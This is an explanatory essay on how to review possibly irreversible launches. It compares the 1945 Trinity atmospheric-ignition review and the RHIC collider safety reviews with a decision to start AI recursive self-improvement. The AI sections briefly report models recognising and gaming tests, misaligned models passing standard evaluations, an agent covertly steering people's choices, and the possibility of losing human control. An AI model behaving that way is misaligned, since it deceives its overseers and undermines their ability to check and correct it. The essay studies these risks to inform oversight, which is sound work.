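# How to decide whether to launch a possibly irreversible AI process: lessons from reviews of experiments with catastrophic risks

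## What a launch decision is, and why self-improving AI may need one

A launch decision is a choice whether to start something that nobody can reliably stop or undo afterwards, when some informed people suspect that it could harm everyone. Such choices are rare. Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York asked four physicists whether its new particle collider could destroy the Earth. Both groups concluded that the disaster they studied would not happen, and both experiments went ahead without catastrophe. AI companies now talk of starting recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build their own successors, and this again raises the question of who decides whether to begin, and on what evidence.

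People make most dangerous technology safer by trial and error. An aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause, and engineers change the design. Regulators withdraw a drug when it turns out to damage the heart. This works because the harm is limited and enough people survive to learn from it. As failures accumulate, people can also estimate roughly how often to expect more.

None of that helps with a launch decision. The harm could reach people who have never heard of the experiment. Nobody could reverse it, and there are no earlier catastrophes of the same kind from which to estimate a rate. The people who understand the danger best are usually the ones who built the machine and want to switch it on. An outside body could in principle weigh the risks instead, but in AI, insiders still decide. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from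 the safety organisation Apollo Research, find that senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists and internal safety committees make the decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse.

### The basic terms

A go/no-go review is an assessment that comes before an act and ends in permission, refusal or permission with conditions. For example, a nuclear regulator holds one when it inspects a finished reactor and lets it start at half power.

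The launch is the step after which a process can no longer be reliably stopped or undone. For the 1945 bomb, the launch was the detonation, because until then the scientists could still have taken the device down from its tower. With AI, the step is harder to identify. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) models the start of the process as pressing a button but acknowledges that the button is mostly a convenient abstraction. He writes that there may be no sharp moment of decision, although people could create one by drawing a clear red line.

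A risk estimate is a figure for how probable a catastrophe is. A risk bound is a weaker claim, an argument that the probability is no higher than some figure. Suppose nature has already run the equivalent of an experiment *n* times without disaster. If each run had a probability *p* of disaster, the chance of *n* harmless runs would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*. A billion harmless runs therefore give a bound of roughly three in a billion, at 95% confidence. The bound would be the same even if the true probability were zero, so quoting it as an estimate can make an experiment look more dangerous than its reviewers believe it to be. The opposite error is to forget that a bound depends on the argument behind it. If nature's runs were not really equivalent to the experiment, the true risk could be higher than the bound.

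Expected deaths are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive comes to eight expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance comes to eight thousand. This measure allows unlikely catastrophes to be compared with road accidents. Comparing risks this way also assumes that a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone is no worse than the certain death of eight people, which is a contestable value judgement.

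### From Good's argument to recursive self-improvement

The idea that AI might need a launch decision goes back to "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

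Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but thought Good had passed over the most disturbing part, which was that such a machine would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

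Good's "unquestionably" is stronger than his premises allow, because they yield only one better machine. For an explosion, that machine must create a better one in turn, and so on, with each improvement large enough that the gains do not shrink to nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, includes this repetition when he states the idea, saying that each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds it implicit in Good's argument, with a first AI creating a second and the second creating a third.

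Ord follows recent writers in calling this chain recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term he credits to a 2001 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He deliberately uses it broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly taper off. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, uses the term much more narrowly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. RSI is already under way by Ord's definition but has not begun by Anthropic's, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it has started.

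Recursive self-improvement (RSI) raises a launch decision in its narrow sense, in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which does the same in turn. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. RSI might result in an intelligence explosion, or it might only produce somewhat better software.

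### Three degrees of AI involvement

Much of the confusion about RSI comes from running together three ways of using AI to make AI.

In the mildest form, AI helps human researchers. For example, a programmer asks a chatbot for a few lines of code, reads them, and pastes them in. The programmer decides what to build and does most of the building.

Next, AI does most of the work under human direction. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, people chose an open problem in AI safety and wrote the scoring rubric, and AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) designed every experiment. Anthropic thinks this way of working will probably become normal in the industry. People would still set research directions and judge results, but they would get far more done.

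Finally, AI builds its successor alone. It picks the research questions, runs the experiments, trains the new system and decides that the system is fit to use. In Anthropic's description, the speed of progress would depend on the supply of computing power, and people would mostly oversee and check a "virtual lab" that AI systems run.

The border that matters for a launch decision, between directed and autonomous work, is blurred. Pistillo and colleagues describe a six-level scale for AI research tasks, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. They also separate three functions that a company can hand over to AI: doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions about it. In their account, the handover is complete only when AI agents have both the capability and the authority to perform all three. If a laboratory's agents could do everything but its staff had to approve each new training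 run, the work would therefore still count as directed.

That approval may not reflect much human judgement. Conitzer worries that people will stop understanding the process and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them with a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and asks whether the judge will ever go against the label. There is some direct evidence for this worry. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had covert instructions to favour. A company could therefore move from directed to autonomous work without changing its rules, because the people who sign have stopped exercising their own judgement.

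### Why the question is live in late 2026

Developers have begun to describe RSI as close. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI has written of "early signs" of it in today's systems. Anthropic says RSI is neither here yet nor inevitable, but reports that AI already writes most of the company's code. Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%. Fortune (2026) reported that in July staff from rival companies jointly asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, and that they singled out systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. Leaders and ministers from twenty countries then called for human control of the most advanced models in *A Call for Control of Frontier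 AI Models* (2026), and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) came in November. Even so, Connor Martin argues in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could well prevent a slowdown. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warn that once an intelligence explosion begins "the window for action may close".

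### Where the comparison with physics is weak

The physics reviews are the closest precedents for a decision about RSI, but physicists had two advantages that AI researchers lack. They could reason from largely settled theory, and that theory implied that the danger was near zero. The debate over colliders was about how small the probability of catastrophe was and whether to trust the estimates.

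AI has no such theory. Conitzer describes a working group at an October 2026 event organised by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with RSI. One person assigned to it dropped out because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from repairing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with what is good for the world. One condition was that the resulting AI should not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer attributes this range to the participants picturing different events. Some imagined a stronger version of present AI that stays mostly inside computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in terms people can follow, or AI whose concepts are beyond human understanding. He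 does not know how one would argue that one of these is likely and another is not. One conversation at one event is weak evidence about a whole field, but physicists reviewing a collider could not have estimated its risk if they had disagreed about what a collision is.

The quantitative work is in a similar state. Much of it depends on a quantity that Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, *r*. It measures whether AI systems, once they do all the research, would expand the research workforce fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. If *r* is below 1, progress fades; at exactly 1, it continues at the same rate; and above 1, it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Central estimates from historical data for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If those values held and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about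 a year and a half.

Computing power may well be another obstacle. The limited data also suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as AI models grow. Nobody has measured this yet, and whether there is a tenfold acceleration or none depends on it.

Ord finds a further weakness in the equations themselves. The usual models assume that a measure of AI capability, *A*, grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself, d*A*/d*t* = *kA<sup>r</sup>*. (This *r* is different from the one above, though 1 is again the dividing line.) With any power above 1, capability becomes infinite at a finite date. If the rate is proportional to *A* log *A* instead, capability still overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite at every date. Ord also shows that growth to infinity in finite time requires the interval between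 AI generations to shrink towards zero. He does not expect real infinities, and treats them as signs of where a model must break down. His result is still a problem for a reviewer, because a modest change to an untested equation changes the kind of growth it predicts. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast where automated AI research will lead, and that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

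Nobody in a position to know puts the risk near zero either, and nobody offers a bound of one in a billion. Chan and colleagues regard the impacts as uncertain, but list human extinction among the possible results of losing control. OpenAI, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, says recursive self-improvement "could result in humans losing practical control over AI development".

Two more differences make AI harder to review. First, AI models, unlike colliding atomic nuclei, increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, as Pistillo and colleagues note. Standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that its developers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, that is, to pursue goals they do not want. Second, society may lose the chance to learn from milder accidents. Ord points out that RSI would allow bigger jumps in capability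 from one model to the next, which might skip the intermediate systems whose failures could have served as a warning.

The physics cases are still worth studying closely because their reviews took place under nearly ideal conditions. A fault that appeared even in those reviews is likely to be worse in a field that lacks comparable theory.

### Three criticisms and the evidence on them

Critics have found three main faults in past reviews. The first is argument failure, meaning that the safety argument may be unsound because its theory, model or calculation is wrong. If a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, almost all of the danger may come from the possible mistake. The second is conflict of interest, since reviewers often belong to the institution that wants to proceed or to the profession that would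 benefit. The third is lack of legitimacy, because even a sound argument from disinterested reviewers does not establish that they, or the people they advise, have the right to accept a risk on behalf of everyone else.

No single kind of evidence covers all of these. Case records from nuclear testing, particle physics, biology, spaceflight and the ocean show how people ran their reviews, but they cannot show how often a review misses a global catastrophe, because nobody would survive the worst failure to record it. Probability theory and known error rates in science help with argument failure, and risk analysis helps with deciding how small a chance would be small enough. Studies of reviewers cover conflict of interest, while court rulings and surveys cover who may consent for whom. The evidence on AI also includes measurements from inside the companies and records of how those companies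 make decisions. Game theory helps with a problem the collider physicists did not face, which is that a rival may launch anyway. Draft rules and treaties show what governments and researchers have proposed to do about that problem.

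## Case record: the review before the first atomic bomb test

The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere arose within the bomb programme, three years before the first bomb was built. In July 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to assess whether an atomic bomb was feasible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present, and reports that, by tradition, the group settled the question quickly and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb gets its energy from fusing light nuclei, and needs a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, to heat its fuel until it ignites. Teller saw that air also contains light nuclei, so a fission bomb that could ignite heavy hydrogen might also ignite the nitrogen in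 the atmosphere.

Bethe dismissed the idea. In a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023), he said he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to Michigan to consult his superior, Arthur Compton, who had a holiday house there. Compton was the leading expert on how light scatters, which was relevant because very hot air cools mainly by giving off radiation. Nautilus dates the visit to July 1943, but Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, put it in the summer of 1942, which fits better with the date of the Berkeley meeting. Citing Compton's memoir, they report that the two men thought further experiments were necessary to confirm that the air would not ignite. Work on the bomb continued in the meantime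 because both men feared that Germany was building one.

In a 1991 interview quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe recalled that Teller then gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos. Teller, who had raised the alarm, therefore also chose who checked it, and both men had been at Berkeley. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the calculations convinced Teller and the others that a runaway explosion was impossible and had only looked possible because Teller's assumptions were so pessimistic.

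None of these accounts mentions anyone telling the President or Congress. Hitler, however, did hear of a similar worry. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction could continue without end, and got no final answer. Speer later wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the prospect but also joked about it.

The test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, under the authority of Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, the officer in charge of the whole project. The date mattered to them because, as *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) explains, if the test had been postponed, President Truman would have begun the Potsdam negotiations without knowing whether he had a working bomb. Hours before the test, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. Groves was displeased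 at first, but later decided that the joke had calmed people.

Ord, Nautilus, and Wiescher and Langanke describe no meeting in July 1945 at which anyone reassessed the ignition risk and accepted it. The key decision seems to have been the one to continue in 1942, and the theorists' calculations then made people comfortable with it. Germany's surrender in May 1945 ended the race that had justified continuing, but there is no sign that anyone reconsidered the decision.

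### Heat gained against heat lost

The fullest version of the safety argument is in a 1946 Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They reasoned that nuclear burning can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation, so they calculated both rates.

For the gain, they took the reaction they feared most, in which two nitrogen nuclei fuse into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). On average, each nitrogen nucleus then contributes energy at the rate

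½ *N* ⟨*σv*⟩ *Q*

Here *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, *v* is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and *Q* is the energy released per reaction. The cross-section, *σ*, is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets denote an average over the speeds found at a given temperature. The factor of one half appears because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

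Nobody had measured *σ* for nitrogen, so the authors deliberately exaggerated it. They assumed that nuclei fuse whenever they touch, and that every fusion releases the full 17.7 MeV. The gain is then about 0.42√*T* MeV per microsecond for each nucleus, where *T* is the temperature in MeV. (Physicists often state very high temperatures as energies, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 12 billion degrees.) They also calculated a less extreme case, in which electrical repulsion between nuclei makes fusion much rarer at low temperatures.

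The heated air loses energy through its electrons. The helium nuclei first share their energy with other nuclei, which pass some of it on to the electrons. As electrons swerve past nuclei, they give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. This loss keeps the electrons cooler than the nuclei. To find out how much cooler, the authors calculated the temperature at which electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it.

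They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. Any value above 1 means the burning dies out. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures, but they found it disquieting that it falls as the air gets hotter, to "only about 1.6 just beyond a 10-MeV temperature" (quoted in Wiescher, *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*).

The factor of 1.6 understates the safety margin because it applies at 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the air around a bomb at about one million degrees. The factor of 1.6 was also calculated with the exaggerated fusion rate.

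The report's second argument is that a bomb could not heat enough air to ignite the atmosphere. The helium nuclei travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy, so a fireball with a smaller radius would lose energy to the cold air around it. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air, and the report estimates that at most 1% would. The Trinity bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium. In a much larger fireball, X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy.

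The authors still admitted a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. They also warned that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the burning to spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

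That work began in 1952, when Alexander Zucker and others at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. They found fusion less likely than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told Zucker directly why the data mattered. In 1975 the Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the whole calculation by computer, and its director described the work in a letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). His staff assumed a fusion rate far above the measured one and a bomb of 375 megatons, more than 15,000 times as powerful as Trinity. In the calculation, the burning still stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy.

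### What was on paper before the test

The 1946 report is dated 14 August, thirteen months after the Trinity test, so it could not have cleared the test. *Forestalling atmospheric ignition* mistakenly places the report six months before the explosion.

There are few records of the earlier calculations. Oppenheimer summarised the Berkeley meeting in a memorandum of 20 August 1942, which Chadwick and colleagues cite for what it says about fusion fuels. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report on ignition in 1943, but it is known mainly from references to it. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote in 1947 that the calculations had shown energy losses exceeding gains "by a reasonable factor" at any temperature. So the theorists did the calculations before the test, but it is much harder to establish which assumptions they used or how large a margin they found.

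The physicists had no measurements of nitrogen fusion. Wiescher and Langanke conclude that without them nobody could rule out ignition at the time, although Bethe's estimates made it very unlikely. The physicists may have had better evidence about energy loss. Wiescher describes secret wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame that supported Compton's estimates of that loss, though he infers some of the details from results published later. If he is right, the physicists had tested their estimates of energy loss and were comparing them with a deliberately high guess at the energy from fusion.

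In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not possibly ignite the atmosphere, and that the risk had been greater at the Trinity test because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a motive for drawing the contrast.

Bethe's article gave the public a safety argument in March 1946, five months before the Los Alamos report. The argument relied partly on the stars, which contain the same elements as air and water at much higher temperatures, yet burn slowly, over millions of years. He acknowledged that this was only supporting evidence, since astronomers' knowledge of temperatures inside stars was theoretical. He also insisted that any improved bomb would need a new, detailed check before it was tested. The Los Alamos report stayed secret until 1973 according to Batzel, or 1979 according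 to Wiescher and Langanke, so outsiders could not examine the full argument for at least 25 years.

### Compton's three in a million

The one number people cite for this review comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She reported that he had decided not to proceed if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

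The physicist Adrian Kent examined the claim in a critique of collider safety reviews, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He found nothing in the 1946 report from which a probability could be derived. The safety factor is a ratio of two rates of energy flow. Converting a ratio of 1.6 or 1,000 into a chance of disaster requires an estimate of how likely the theory is to be wrong, and the report gives no such estimate. In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure. Bethe, replying through the physicist Kurt Gottfried, suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large".

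Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably said it. If Buck had misunderstood him, Compton could easily have corrected her, and he would have wanted to, because her account implied that he had gambled with humanity's future. As far as Kent knows, he never did. If Compton did say it, one of the most senior scientists on the project believed that a real risk of about three in a million was the most he could accept in wartime.

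There are also reasons to doubt the article's account. Nautilus points out that many of its quotations from Compton repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of an interview took place. Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton, and maintained that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but simply impossible. Compton also says in the article that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting three chances in a million. His silence after the article appeared is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, because Kent himself notes that the article caused no controversy, so Compton had little reason to respond.

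The figure is almost no help in judging how dangerous the test was. It may record what Compton, looking back in the 1950s, felt would have been a tolerable risk. It is poor evidence that anyone set a limit in 1942 and checked the calculations against it, since no document from the time mentions such a limit.

### The review as a procedure

The review had several strengths. A member of the team raised the danger early, when the project would have lost relatively little by stopping, and his leader took it to his own superior. The people who checked the physics were among the best in the world at it, and in the surviving version of their analysis they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. Ord gives them credit for this and suspects that other teams would have dismissed the concern.

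The harmless outcome is very weak evidence that the review procedure was sound. By the formula for harmless runs given earlier, a single run without disaster shows, at 95% confidence, only that the probability of disaster was below 95%. Even if the probability had been one in ten, the test would probably have ended safely, and the physicists would have looked just as careful afterwards. People can now be confident that the atmosphere was safe because of physics work done after the test, including the measurements at Oak Ridge and the Livermore calculation.

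Ord's main criticism is that the conditions of the review made mistakes harder to find. Secrecy ruled out external review, so the calculation got less outside scrutiny than a typical academic paper. The scientists wanted their country to have the bomb, which made them vulnerable to motivated thinking. Their competence did not guarantee a correct answer either, as Los Alamos showed in 1954 when it badly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb. Ord also doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for everyone that the checking was thorough enough.

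The lack of a threshold for calling off the test was a separate weakness. Suppose the pessimistic calculation had given a safety factor of 0.9 at a temperature the bomb might conceivably reach. Some of the physicists would reasonably have replied that the assumptions were exaggerated and the true factor was higher. Others might have wanted to wait for measurements of nitrogen fusion. Nobody is known to have decided in advance how to settle such a disagreement, and by July 1945 the timetable favoured going ahead.

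Wartime secrecy made some of these faults hard to avoid, but the project could have addressed others without telling anyone outside it. Ord suggests that it could have appointed a "red team" to build the strongest possible case against proceeding, including the argument that even a small remaining chance of catastrophe was too great. A second group of the project's physicists could also have worked on the problem separately, to see whether they reached the same conclusion for the same reasons.

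## Case record: the safety reviews of particle colliders

The physicists at Los Alamos assessed the risks of their bomb in secret, during a war. Half a century later, two laboratories considered in peacetime whether a new particle collider could destroy the Earth, and they published their reasoning. A collider accelerates two beams of particles in opposite directions and smashes them together so physicists can study what comes out. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven collides gold nuclei. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reaches much higher energies and collides mainly protons, but also lead nuclei.

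The Brookhaven review began with a reader's letter about black holes at RHIC, which *Scientific American* printed in July 1999 with a reply from the physicist Frank Wilczek. He dismissed black holes but raised the possibility of a hypothetical object called a strangelet. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, recall that he compared it to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes any ocean it touches. Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that his comments set off a surge of media inquiries.

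Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, then requested a report from four physicists: Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson calls Wilczek the "inadvertent rabble-rouser". Jaffe, Busza and colleagues write in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that Marburger wanted the safety arguments about every scenario gathered into "a single comprehensive report". In the charge they quote, he did not ask how small a risk would be acceptable.

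The panel finished by the end of September, at most three months after the letter appeared. Brookhaven was already preparing the machine for use, and the panel saw no reason to delay it. Brookhaven put the report on its website, and the journal *Reviews of Modern Physics* published a revised version in 2000.

### The three feared mechanisms

Vacuum decay would be the most destructive outcome. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, much as water can be liquid or ice. If the present state is not the most stable one, a violent enough collision might push a small region into a lower-energy state. The new state would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

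A microscopic black hole could, in principle, swallow the matter around it and grow until it consumed the planet. The Brookhaven panel calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be at least 10<sup>22</sup> times weaker than the nuclear force, far too weak to form a black hole.

Most of the report was about strangelets, which are small lumps of matter made of up, down and strange quarks. Protons and neutrons consist of only up and down quarks. Strange quarks are heavier and normally decay into these. But identical quarks cannot occupy the same state, so packing many together forces some into high-energy states. Turning some of them into strange quarks can then lower the total energy. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei.

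The danger would depend on the strangelet's electric charge. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei, which are also positive, and remain harmlessly in the collider wall. A negative one would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat. According to Dar and colleagues, it would sink to the centre of the Earth after growing to about 0.3 billionths of a gram. It might then turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

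The panel listed four conditions for such a catastrophe. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and small strangelets would have to last long enough to do damage. Their most stable form would have to carry a negative charge. A collision between heavy nuclei would also have to be able to make such a strangelet. The panel considered each condition unlikely.

### Evidence from the Moon

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei. They have struck the Moon's iron-bearing soil for billions of years, with no atmosphere to stop them. The panel estimated that energetic iron nuclei hit iron nuclei on the Moon about 60 billion times a second, or roughly 10<sup>28</sup> times over the Moon's lifetime. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> gold collisions in ten years. If every lunar collision were equivalent to one at RHIC, the formula for harmless runs would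 put the chance of disaster over those ten years below about 6 × 10<sup>−17</sup>.

The comparison with cosmic-ray collisions is fairly simple for vacuum decay, because the new vacuum would have spread regardless of how fast the collision's products were moving. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 10<sup>47</sup> comparable collisions had occurred close enough, and long enough ago, for their effects to have reached us. The panel used this estimate to put an upper bound of 2 × 10<sup>−36</sup> on the risk.

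Strangelets are harder to rule out in this way. Most lunar collisions have less energy than RHIC's. Most also involve iron, because cosmic rays contain only about one very heavy nucleus, such as gold, for every 100,000 iron nuclei. The bound therefore depends on which lunar collisions count as equivalent to RHIC's. The panel also refined its calculation between the two versions of the paper, making the bounds about ten times tighter.

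| Lunar collisions that count as equivalent | Bound over ten years, first version | Bound over ten years, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, lower energy | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, RHIC's energy | None | None |

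The panel took the tightest bound very seriously because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron was a reasonable substitute for gold. Both are theoretical judgements, and someone who accepts neither cannot use the Moon's survival to bound the risk.

### Slow products and fast ones

The lunar argument also has a loophole involving speed. RHIC's two beams have equal and opposite momentum, so whatever they create can emerge almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, its momentum carries most of the products forward at close to the speed of light. Strangelets would be about as fragile as nuclei, so a fast one would probably break up when it hit other nuclei. Dar and colleagues estimated that a strangelet moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light would have a fair chance of coming to rest intact.

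If strangelets form only at the centre of a collision, with little motion relative to the colliding pair, those from RHIC would survive, while those on the Moon would break up. The Moon's survival would then not show that RHIC is safe. The panel's bounds avoid this problem by assuming that some strangelets come out nearly at rest relative to the lunar soil.

Dar and colleagues avoided the assumption by finding a natural collision that resembles a collider's. Occasionally two cosmic rays with almost equal energies meet head-on in space, so their products move slowly. Any strangelets among them would drift in the interstellar gas until some of that gas collapsed into a star. The strangelets would then consume the star, which would probably look like a supernova.

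Let *p* be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. From the rate of head-on collisions over ten billion years, Dar and colleagues estimated that the gas that forms a star like the Sun would contain about 10<sup>16</sup>*p* strangelets. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and colleagues assumed that supernovae caused by strangelets could not have raised this rate by more than half without anyone noticing, which requires *p* to be below 10<sup>−19</sup>. Multiplying this limit by RHIC's 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions over ten years gives an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance of making a dangerous strangelet. In their most pessimistic case, in which strangelets consume stars too slowly to cause explosions, the bound is 2 in a million.

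This argument fails if strangelets are unstable. A strangelet that lasted longer than about a ten-millionth of a second would have time to stop near RHIC and start growing. Yet if strangelets lasted for much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, those produced in space would decay harmlessly. The lunar argument does not have this weakness, but neither argument would work if strangelets were unstable and also formed only at the centre of collisions. The revised Brookhaven paper concedes that no "totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" exists.

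In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Adrian Kent (2000) played devil's advocate and looked for further gaps. He pointed out that the supernova bound depends strongly on the speed below which strangelets survive. By Dar and colleagues' own formula, the bound would be a thousand times weaker if that speed were a hundredth of the speed of light instead of a tenth. Kent also suggested that strangelets might become harmless after absorbing hydrogen in space, yet keep growing after absorbing heavier nuclei on Earth. Without claiming that the risk was large, he argued that anyone who quotes a bound of 2 in 100 million needs to be at least that confident in every assumption behind it, and that neither group had shown that they were.

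### The withdrawn reassurance

The first version of the Brookhaven report said that two of the weaker lunar bounds still left "a comfortable margin of error". One of these bounds allowed up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. The report also said that Dar and colleagues' limit on *p* was 10<sup>8</sup> times lower than "the value required for the safety of RHIC". That value was about 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> per collision. At that rate, the collider would make an average of one dangerous strangelet over its lifetime, with about a 63% chance of making at least one.

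Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. If *p* were equal to their limit, a run that long would also have about a 63% chance of causing a disaster. Both groups compared the expected number of disasters with one, but they needed to ask how far below one it had to be for the risk to be acceptable. Even the bound of 2 in 100 million, which Kent converts into as many as 120 expected deaths, is not obviously small enough.

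After Kent criticised these statements, the panel removed them. In the revised version, the panel members write that they "do not attempt to decide" what upper limit on the probability would be acceptable, that they do not consider the cosmic-ray analyses central to the case for safety, and that they ultimately rely on "compelling physics arguments". In the first version, they had written that they tried, whenever possible, not to rely on theory alone.

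Kent considers the revision an adequate scientific response but is troubled by its implications for public policy. As he understands it, the US government relied partly on the original arguments when it authorised the experiments, and so did well-publicised reassurances. He knows of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek reauthorisation or to tell the press and public that the safety case had changed. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version.

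Kent was an outside critic, so Brookhaven and the government may have communicated without his knowledge, but anyone could see which version was on the website. If his account is right, the scientific part of the process worked, because an outsider found an error and the authors corrected it within about a year. But the correction had no effect on the permission, and apparently nobody was responsible for deciding whether it should. Kent also thinks that more theoretical work, perhaps combined with a cautious first round of experiments, could almost certainly have tightened the bounds before the full programme began.

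### The case for relying on theory

The panel had a serious argument that theory was enough, because there was a separate reason to doubt each of the four conditions for a catastrophe. Searches had found no stable strange matter. Surface effects should make small lumps less stable than large ones, and a collision could produce only small lumps. Strange quarks are heavier than the others, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, which would leave it positively charged.

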